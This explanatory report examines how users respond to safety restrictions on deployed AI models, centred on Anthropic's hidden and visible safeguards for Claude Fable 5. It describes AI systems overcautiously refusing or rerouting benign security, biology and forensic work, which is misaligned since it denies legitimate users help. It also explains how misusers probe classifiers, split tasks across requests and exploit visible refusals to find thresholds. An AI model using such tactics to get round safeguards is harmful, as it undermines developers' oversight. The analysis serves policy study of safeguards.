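# How Users Adapt to Known Safety Restrictions on Deployed AI Models

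## Restrictions on deployed models and the ways users respond

A deployed AI model is one that its developer has put into service, usually through a website, an app or an interface that other companies' software can call. Developers rarely let such a model do everything it can. They limit its help with weapons or breaking into computers, for example, and sometimes set different limits for different customers. Any such limit is a restriction, and the technical or organisational means of enforcing it is a safeguard.

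Users notice restrictions and change what they do. Most have ordinary purposes and run into restrictions by accident. A few are misusers, who want help with something the developer forbids. Whether a developer should tell users about a restriction beforehand, or tighten it gradually, depends on how both groups would respond. Anthropic has changed its mind about disclosure. It put a hidden restriction into its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, then decided to make it visible (Fortune, 2026).

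### How developers enforce a restriction

Developers layer several safeguards so that if one fails, others remain in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this defence-in-depth.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should decline, and often on human or automated ratings of its answers. This makes the model more likely to refuse but doesn't make it unable to help. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that a model trained to decline a plain request may still comply with an altered version of it. Ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. Training harder against them can make a model decline harmless medical questions.

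A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It often sees more than the user's last message. Anthropic explains in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set one off. Some classifiers check the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

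Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway to miss fewer harmful ones.

Developers can send a blocked request to a fallback, a less capable model that can still answer but is less useful for misuse. Anthropic sends risky cybersecurity requests for Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar rerouting to GPT-5.2. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning and provides no fallback for them.

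Monitoring covers a user's behaviour over many requests. It matters because, as the Forum points out, classifiers can miss a harmful task split across several innocuous requests or several accounts. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, says that a user who repeatedly triggers a filter may receive a warning, a temporary reduction in access, or a ban. The Forum adds human review and, in severe cases, a report to the police.

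Tiered access gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* does this for security professionals. OpenAI says that approved users get fewer classifier refusals when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities, but that its safeguards still block malicious activity. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, draw the underlying distinction between usage restrictions, which make a system hard to use for certain purposes, and user restrictions, which limit certain people's access to it.

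Almost all of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200.

### How users learn where the limits are

Users learn about a restriction most easily when the developer publishes it. Anthropic's help page lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the requests that may trigger a fallback, along with tasks that remain available, such as scanning source code for vulnerabilities. Users can learn from the page which categories of request may be affected, but not how the classifier will rate a particular request.

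Users learn that finer detail from visible refusals, one request at a time. Claude users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. When a customer's suspicious traffic passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access, and the customer's software then receives an error code that identifies the cyber policy as the reason.

The remaining route is probing, which means sending repeated trial requests to find where a restriction begins. Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt may be refused once and answered the next time, and a single trial reveals little. Developers can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, and says it does so "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It limits the charge to the categories in which its classifiers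 produce the fewest false positives, because honest users would otherwise pay for requests blocked by mistake.

People who use a model daily may notice a restriction even when it is partly hidden. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of refusals in conversations about mental health, quotes a user who had learned to recognise the stock phrases of a "soft" refusal, in which the model changes the subject without saying so. She preferred blunt refusals because "they're easy to identify".

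### Visible, announced, stepwise

Discussions of restrictions often fail to distinguish three properties. A restriction is visible if users are told when it has been applied, and silent otherwise. It is announced if the developer makes it public before it takes effect, and immediate otherwise. It is stepwise if the developer introduces it in several stages of increasing strictness rather than all at once.

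The properties vary independently. A developer can switch on a restriction overnight and still show a notice every time it blocks something. It can also describe a restriction in its documentation but apply it silently, so that users may know the restriction exists but can't tell whether it affected their own request. A stepwise restriction may follow a published timetable or change without warning. Steps can also loosen a restriction, as when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and later narrowed it.

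Visible restrictions, advance announcements and gradual tightening each help misusers in a different way. A visible restriction shows them where the limit is. An announcement gives them time to prepare, and gradual tightening gives them both time and a chance to practise on weaker versions of the restriction. Evidence that silent restrictions protect well is therefore not evidence that sudden ones do.

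"Graduated" is also ambiguous. It can refer to stepwise tightening, tiered access, or escalating enforcement, in which the developer's response increases with a user's misconduct. Only stepwise tightening gives everyone a period under looser rules. Tiered access can be in full force from the first day, and it gives misusers a reason to pose as someone the developer would approve. Under escalating enforcement, the rule itself may never change, but a misuser who gets a warning learns, while the account still works, that the developer has noticed something.

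### What users can do

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its crime novels and forbids it to reveal endings. A curious reader can respond in at least eight ways, and each depends on knowing something different.

| Response | The reader's version | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | She asks about the author's life instead | What the rule permits |
| Give up | She closes the chat | Only that the request failed |
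| Rephrase | She asks whether the book ends sadly | That the first wording met a refusal |
| Probe | She asks about twenty novels to see which endings the bot protects | Whether each attempt was blocked |
| Conceal the purpose | She claims to be writing a review | Which purposes the publisher accepts |
| Return under another account | After a ban, she borrows her brother's login | That the ban applies to the account |
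| Move to another model | She asks a different company's chatbot | That the other model will answer |
| Hurry | She hears the rule starts on Monday and asks about the whole series on Sunday | The starting date |

Honest users also respond in several of these ways. Anthropic's help page recommends editing a flagged message and trying again. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, one participant came to accept a refusal as sensible, and another left ChatGPT for Google's Gemini because Gemini "could guide me somehow". A developer can therefore infer little about a user's motive from a reworded request or a closed account.

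Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often users give up or persist after a refusal, using the randomness of model answers as a natural experiment. He searched conversation logs for near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then compared how often users sent another message after each outcome. Thirteen pairings of a model with a pool of users gave precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

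The response to refusals depends partly on who the users are. Refusals by the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had weighted towards risky requests. Among one group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further, and 17.3% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Kireyev attributes this to a population of persistent users rather than to the model.

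These numbers describe older models on two research-adjacent platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the magnitudes probably do not carry over to the general public. A user who took the same question to a competitor counts as someone who stopped, so the figures cannot separate giving up from displacement, in which blocked activity moves elsewhere.

### The claim and the case against it

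The worry about warning people can be set out as an argument:

1. An announced or stepwise restriction leaves a period in which misusers can still get help that they will later lose.
2. Publication and visible refusals tell misusers roughly where the restriction begins.
3. Misusers use this time and information, by hurrying, rephrasing, concealing their purpose or going elsewhere.
4. Enough of these attempts succeed to give them a capability gain, meaning something they could not have done with the other tools available.
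5. A sudden or silent restriction would have denied them the time and the information, and they could not quickly have made up the loss by probing.

It follows that a restriction known in advance, or tightened slowly, protects less than a sudden or hidden one.

An announcement gives users time and a notice gives them information, almost by definition, but the other claims need evidence. Anthropic asserts in its account of the biology safeguards that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, but it describes no case there. Whether such disguises help a misuser depends on how strong the safeguard is and on what the misuser could have got elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model.

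Comparing known restrictions with sudden or silent ones is hardest, since nobody observes the same misuser under both. Clifford recalls that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. If users can probe a model that quickly, secrecy delays misusers by about a day. But that was in 2023, and safeguards have since improved. The Forum reports that one set of Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak. Knowing where the limit lies may not help a misuser much against a safeguard that strong either. The argument seems strongest for safeguards between these extremes, which hold only while people do not understand them. Anthropic made nearly this point when explaining its reversal over Fable 5, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’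 AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026): "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

The same statement concedes that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. The argument for telling them is that honest users can comply with a rule only if they know it. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* also wanted a model's limits explained before they came to rely on it. However, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of answers and refusals, and found that giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals in that experiment concerned missing knowledge, not safety, and satisfaction is not the same as compliance. Still, the result suggests that a good explanation will not satisfy users of a classifier whose very wide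 safety margin leads to frequent refusals.

Published and visible restrictions are also easier to correct, because users can report a mistaken fallback only if they know it happened. Anthropic asks for such reports, and when it rewrote its biology classifier in August 2026, with advice from internal and external experts, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Mistaken fallbacks matter when judging a restriction overall because it may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

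Deterrence is the only part of the opposing case that directly concerns misusers. Anderljung and Hazell argue that sanctions after the fact discourage misuse. A threat can discourage only people who know about it, so on this view publishing a rule and its penalties stops some misusers from trying. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how many people would be deterred. That number presumably depends on the penalty, since losing an account means little to someone who can open another in a few minutes.

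## The hidden restriction on AI development in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 with new restrictions in four areas. It hid one of them, a limit on help with building advanced AI models, from the users affected. By late Wednesday evening it had promised to make that restriction visible too. The dispute bears on the last step of the argument against warning people, which assumes that misusers could not quickly probe a silent restriction to learn what it keeps from them.

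### What Anthropic hid

Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The two differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic describes in its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures. Three groups of classifiers operated openly from the first day, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and *AI Waves 13* describes it as the main way for a competitor to copy a model. When these classifiers flagged a request, users could see that it went to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

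The fourth area was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for a model's main training run, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original in full. In the original, Anthropic wrote, "These safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The methods Anthropic mentioned were altering the text that reaches the model, shifting the model's internal activity while it works, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than one organisation in 1,000.

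Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but such terms mostly restrain companies that intend to honour them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who gave another reason after the protests. The spokesperson said that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up.

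Anthropic publicly disclosed the restriction but did not tell users when it was applied. The launch announcement listed only the three visible areas and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 took over. The fourth area, AI development, appeared on page 13 of the system card. One commenter on the essay wondered why Anthropic had mentioned the restriction at all, since users could hardly have detected it from the answers. Another replied that a leak would have hurt the company's reputation ten times as much as admitting it.

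### The reversal

Protests began within hours. Some critics objected to the secrecy, some to the restriction itself, and many to both. Anthropic gave way only on the secrecy. In the statement that Willison reproduces, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "every time it happens", as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It apologised and called silence "the wrong tradeoff".

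| | Silent version, 9 June | Visible version, announced 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, with reduced effectiveness | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; on the programming interface, nobody, unless the customer has set up a fallback |
| What the user sees | An ordinary answer | A notice in the apps; a refusal with its reason and category on the programming interface |
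| How much it affects, by Anthropic's account | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure, but not "the vast majority of AI development or research" |

The statement also explained why Anthropic had first hidden the safeguard. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and making a visible safeguard robust against probing would have taken time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch with "very few false positives". Anthropic did not deny these advantages in its apology, but decided that openness mattered more.

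### What a prober learns from a refusal

Someone who probes a visible restriction can tell whether each attempt worked. Automated jailbreak searches often use the result of one attempt to choose the next, and they work badly when those results are unreliable.

A slightly worse answer is weak evidence that a model has been restricted, because a model at full strength also gives mediocre answers. Suppose the full-strength model answers a hard question brilliantly one time in five, while the weakened model never does. A user learns little from one ordinary answer, because the full-strength model gives one four times in five. If the answers are independent, the user needs 14 ordinary answers in a row before the chance of such a run from the full-strength model falls below 5%. With a visible notice, the user would have known immediately. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises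 whenever a model's answers vary enough in quality and good ones are rare.

In the new version, refusals sent through the API include a category, so a customer can tell whether a request was flagged for AI development or for cybersecurity. Honest customers need this information to work out why their software has stopped, but it also helps misusers work out why they were blocked.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a developer that visibly downgrades people gives everyone "an oracle on what does and does not hit your classifier". Misusers can then find requests that fall just short of triggering it, so the developer has to make the classifier stricter and block more harmless requests from honest users. A silent classifier can work with a smaller safety margin. On this account, Anthropic chose silence partly to spare its users, and Mowshowitz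 thinks it was the gentlest option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers people received.

### Would the silence have held?

A commenter on the essay called the restriction security by obscurity and predicted that Chinese laboratories would need only a few hours to recognise weakened answers, which they would then treat as refusals. Another commenter doubted that people who had never seen the model's full ability in AI research could easily recognise weakened answers.

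The first commenter conceded that nobody could recognise the weakened answers if they were about as good as the others, but he argued that the restriction would then not be protecting anything. This is a serious problem for silent restrictions, because the loss of quality that makes them effective can also expose them. They can still work if the model's value to a rival lies in rare breakthroughs, since a developer can then remove most of that value while leaving nearly every answer looking normal.

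In that case a prober can still find the pattern by asking many more times, but doing so may attract attention. One commenter argued that a misuser can send only so many suspicious requests before Anthropic sees a pattern and responds. The first commenter replied that honest users would also repeat their questions if good answers were rare, so the misuser would be harder to pick out. How well this hides the misuser depends on the subject. Few people outside the forbidden activity have reason to ask repeatedly about training systems for frontier models, but many researchers ask about neighbouring topics.

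Weakening a model without leaving traces is also a technical problem. Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The launched version did not score higher than the unrestricted model on Anthropic's measures of model distress, but those measures don't show whether an expert could have spotted the weaker answers.

Hiding a restriction probably makes it harder to probe, especially for people who can make only a few attempts and have nothing to compare the answers with. Anthropic's restriction was aimed at rival AI developers, who have money for many attempts and whose staff judge the quality of AI research every day. Against them, hiding the restriction may have caused little delay, though nobody has measured how much.

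### What silence costs honest users

Honest users could not report false positives because they had no way to recognise them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that without these reports, Anthropic loses much of its incentive to make a classifier more precise. The 0.03% estimate was equally hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz notes that many people on social media confidently claimed the true rate was much higher.

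The essay also argues that Anthropic could have widened the restriction without anybody noticing. Users might have sensed that the model had become worse, but they could not have known whether a broader safeguard or an unrelated change was the cause. They had recent reason to be suspicious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that earlier in the year developers had complained that changes Anthropic quietly rolled out to its programming tool, Claude Code, had made it worse.

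Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports fears that the policy would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model. One commenter on the essay added that if an outside group measured a lower score than Anthropic had published, the company could always say the safeguard had been active during the test.

The restriction's most damaging effect may be that users lose trust in answers it never touched. Mowshowitz compares the 0.03% of requests for which Anthropic expected to weaken the answer with a hypothetical 3% whose senders fear that it did. He would prefer a visible restriction on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as the silent one, because those users would know they were affected and still get an answer from Opus 4.8. His percentages are illustrations, not survey results. But Anthropic's case for narrow targeting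 counted only the requests that the safeguard would alter, and left out the users who would wonder whether theirs were among them.

Mowshowitz also observes that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, such as by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. He is right that restrictions can be more or less hidden. But a limit trained into a model is part of the product that everyone tests and buys. Anthropic's safeguard changed the product only for requests that a classifier picked out, while users had good reason to believe that nothing had changed.

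### Why the more dangerous areas had visible restrictions

The essay itself notes that if hiding a restriction protects so well, Anthropic had more reason to do it against hackers and people seeking biological weapons than against rival developers. For example, Fable 5 could pretend to search a service for security flaws and report only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell this from a real failure to find serious ones.

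The apology suggests a partial answer. Anthropic presented silence as a way to launch quickly before it had a robust visible safeguard. It already had experience with visible safeguards elsewhere. According to the system card, all its recent frontier models have had classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests. The classifier for AI development was new, so silence may have been a stopgap until that safeguard matured. This would fit Anthropic's decision to rely on visible blocks where it feared the worst harm, though Anthropic did not make the comparison explicitly.

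The kind of harm may matter too. Slightly worse help slows a rival developer down, which was the purpose. Someone trying to make a weapon may need only one correct answer, so even a weakened answer could help too much. In cybersecurity, silent weakening would also endanger honest users. A hospital's security team that asked for flaws in its own network and got a short, reassuring list would leave the other flaws unfixed.

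Competitors can use distillation to copy a model, which makes it similar to the conduct that the hidden restriction targeted, but Anthropic restricted distillation visibly from the start. Distillation therefore doesn't fit a simple division between danger and commerce, and the company's decision to hide the other restriction did not come from a general policy for dealing with competitors.

### How researchers responded

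The clearest reported change in behaviour was avoidance. The essay describes conversations with friends who do technical AI safety research, much of it close to frontier model development. Hardly any could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5, even though the restriction may never have applied to them. This evidence comes from one person's acquaintances in the first 24 hours, so it can't show how common such avoidance was or whether it would have lasted.

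Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy made it more credible that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

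Making the restriction visible could not resolve Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert, in an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, credited the company with acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved.

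Over the longer term, some users may respond by moving to other AI systems. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a published letter, claims that restrictions by Anthropic and the US government have accelerated efforts by businesses and states to secure AI that nobody else can cut off. The letter groups the visible limits on competing models with the government's actions, so it offers no evidence that hiding a restriction, in particular, drove anyone away.

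### False positives after the change

Anthropic warned that its refined classifiers might produce more false positives, as one would expect from its argument for keeping the restriction hidden. It says in the revised system card that it prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The card no longer gives an estimate to compare with the original 0.03%.

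Individual reports suggest that the visible classifier flagged some harmless work. One commenter on the essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good, and the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. This supports the case for silence, which requires that even an attentive user may fail to recognise a weaker model from its answers. It also supports the case against, because honest users would hardly ever have noticed when the silent version flagged their work by mistake.

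Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's visible safeguards intervened in about 5% of a typical user's requests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials met a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. These figures combine all the classifiers and don't separate out the effect of the one for AI development.

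Users could at least see these mistakes and check whether they persisted. On the Wednesday after the release, Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. By the time its article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Anthropic made a larger correction in August, also for biology, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback. Neither improvement shows whether the classifier for AI development became more accurate.

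### What became of the silent restriction

The silent version ran for a few days at most, too briefly to show how misusers would have adapted. In that time a rival developer would have had to notice the weaker answers, work out which requests produced them and find an alternative, and someone outside would have had to observe all this. The visible version was also soon interrupted. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that a US export control order led Anthropic to shut Fable 5 down for every user. Anthropic later restored it with a published account of its cyber classifiers.

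Willison (2026) wrote on 10 June that he believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared the system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, and listed the covert safeguard among the choices that appeared specific to Anthropic. Researchers making such comparisons can find only the restrictions that developers disclose. For the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas, but these examples do not show how the company now treats AI development.

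The reaction may also affect how much developers disclose. Critics learned of the restriction from Anthropic's system card, and the company then faced two days of anger over what it had disclosed. One commenter on the essay feared that the next silent restriction would not be disclosed at all.

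## The published cyber restrictions of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic was much more open about its cybersecurity restrictions than about those on AI development. In July 2026 it published a detailed list of the cyber tasks it meant to block and those it meant to allow. If telling people about a restriction helps misusers, the effect might show here, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of other recent changes. Shortly before publishing the list, Anthropic had taken the model offline for nearly three weeks because of a US government order, then brought it back with a stricter classifier.

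### The suspension

In early June, Anthropic gave more vetted organisations access to its Mythos models. It wrote at the time that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the models' cyber capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. About a week later, as the security magazine CSO noted, Anthropic declared its safeguards strong enough for a general release. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers cautiously, and estimated in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that they would trigger in under 5% of sessions.

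On the night of Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

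This restriction was unusually sudden. It gave people misusing the model no time to rush in requests beforehand, and it gave hospitals, programmers and Anthropic's own foreign-born employees no time to prepare.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use). In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

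Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

The government disagreed. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the bypass as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

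Anthropic had tested the outputs the researchers obtained and found that they could have got them elsewhere. The government seems to have worried more that if one technique could get past the safeguard, another might reach the abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic's comparison cannot rule this out, because it covers only the outputs in a single report. Still, Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

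Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, not the variations a determined misuser would presumably try next. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, its assessment conflicted with that of another part of the government, which had found the old safeguards inadequate a few weeks earlier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

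### Four classes of request

After the return, Anthropic published the scheme its cyber classifiers are meant to follow. Two of the scheme's four classes are "dual use", meaning the same task can help an attacker or a defender.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware; evading security software; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
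| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses); writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
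| Benign use | Debugging; repairing known flaws; analysing malware; responding to a break-in | Allow it; any block is likely to be a false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as evading security software in a test. It blocks these uses anyway because the help benefits attackers far more than defenders. For high-risk tasks, the important facts are who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier usually cannot establish either from the text of a request.

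The limit on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other widely available models can do, so a task can move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic has in effect made capability gain part of the rule, and its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same comparison. Even users who have read the rule need to know what rival models can find to tell which class a task falls into.

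The scheme makes no such allowance for exploit development, which it counts as high-risk whether or not weaker models can do it. This fits poorly with Anthropic's defence in June, when the company described the Amazon bypass, including the exploit demonstration, as routine defensive work. Judged by the type of task, the safeguard had failed to block something it was meant to block, even though the bypass added little capability.

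Misusers probably learned less from the list than its length suggests. Someone who wants ransomware already knows that it is forbidden. A jailbreak depends mostly on how a request is worded, and the list covers topics and contains almost nothing about wording. Honest users learned more practical things, such as that they could expect help with repairing a known flaw but not with proving that an attacker could exploit it.

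### Why the model may refuse a librarian

A librarian who maintains her library's loan software might ask Fable 5 to check the code for security flaws before she puts the software online.

Her purpose is harmless, but the class of her request depends on what is in the code. The request is low-risk dual use if the code's flaws are ordinary ones that other models could find, and high-risk if the code contains a subtle flaw that only Fable 5 would notice. Nobody knows which it is until a model has searched the code. An attacker who had stolen the code could send the same message.

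Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and gives hers a 15, and that Anthropic blocked requests scoring at least 30 on an earlier model but blocks those scoring at least 10 on Fable 5. The earlier model would have answered her, but on Fable 5 she gets a notice and Opus 4.8 does the search. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did make the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

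The wider margin also catches more harmless requests. If 1,000 requests score between 10 and 30, and attackers sent five of them, the lower threshold catches those five along with 995 from people like the librarian. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more the attackers could have done with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, which may answer their requests anyway.

The librarian can adapt by using an ordinary scanning tool to find a suspicious line and then asking Fable 5 to repair it, which is benign use. But this works only for flaws she has already found, and she wanted Fable 5 to find the others.

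Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that many jailbreaks are narrow. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary only gets help with requests like the librarian's, which are far from ransomware. This weakens the argument against telling people where a restriction lies, because knowing where blocking starts is of little use to an attacker if it starts far from anything dangerous. But this protection depends on a wide margin, which also blocks requests from honest users.

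### Inviting people to probe

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, and invited outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. Neither post announcing the programme mentions a reward. The company said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

Other people probed the model as part of their jobs, including Amazon's researchers and the government's testers. Such probing can help a developer. Anthropic had a classifier aimed at the technique Amazon reported within about two and a half weeks of the report. Misusers who find a bypass have good reason to keep it secret, so invited probing protects only if honest researchers tend to find the same weaknesses first. Anthropic says this is its aim. There seems to be no public record of how many findings people submitted through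 HackerOne or how serious they were, so outsiders can't judge how often the company succeeds.

### How defenders adapted

The wide margin affected security workers immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO around the launch that the safeguards had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. In July, Anthropic classified incident response and log analysis as benign. Rerouting Lee's work was therefore the kind of mistake the company accepted in order to miss fewer attacks.

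The easiest adaptation was to accept the answer from Opus 4.8. Other users applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals fewer blocks. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security company's acceptance in August, and another vendor announced its own in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. These announcements are partly advertising. They show that some firms were accepted, but firms that Anthropic turned down have little reason to publish that.

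Some users had trouble even applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that restrictions stopped most of his prompts to Anthropic's Opus. Anthropic told him to request access through Cursor, but Cursor replied that it was still working on this and would offer it to enterprise teams first. In the summer, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so approved users got looser rules on a weaker model but faced the same restrictions on Fable 5 as before.

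A third group moved to open-weight models. The fullest individual account is ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November. Its author, a product engineer, asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard interrupted the repair. He refused to apply for verification because he would have had to wait several days, accept data retention and hand over an identity document. Instead he used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem, fixed it and checked the fix.

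Under Anthropic's July scheme, blocking that repair looks like a clear false positive. The same author complains that Claude won't help him check whether someone could adapt a published exploit to attack his services. That request is closer to exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. A more accurate classifier would allow the repair but still block the exploit check.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a larger organisation in the same position. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI model in July, its usual cloud model refused the forensic work. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Bianco says the switch delayed its response. He identifies the model that refused only as Hugging Face's "primary cloud LLM", so it may not have been Fable 5. Bianco writes for Cisco's security research group and argues that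 companies should keep a less restricted model in reserve. He admits that most of them lack Hugging Face's skill at switching quickly.

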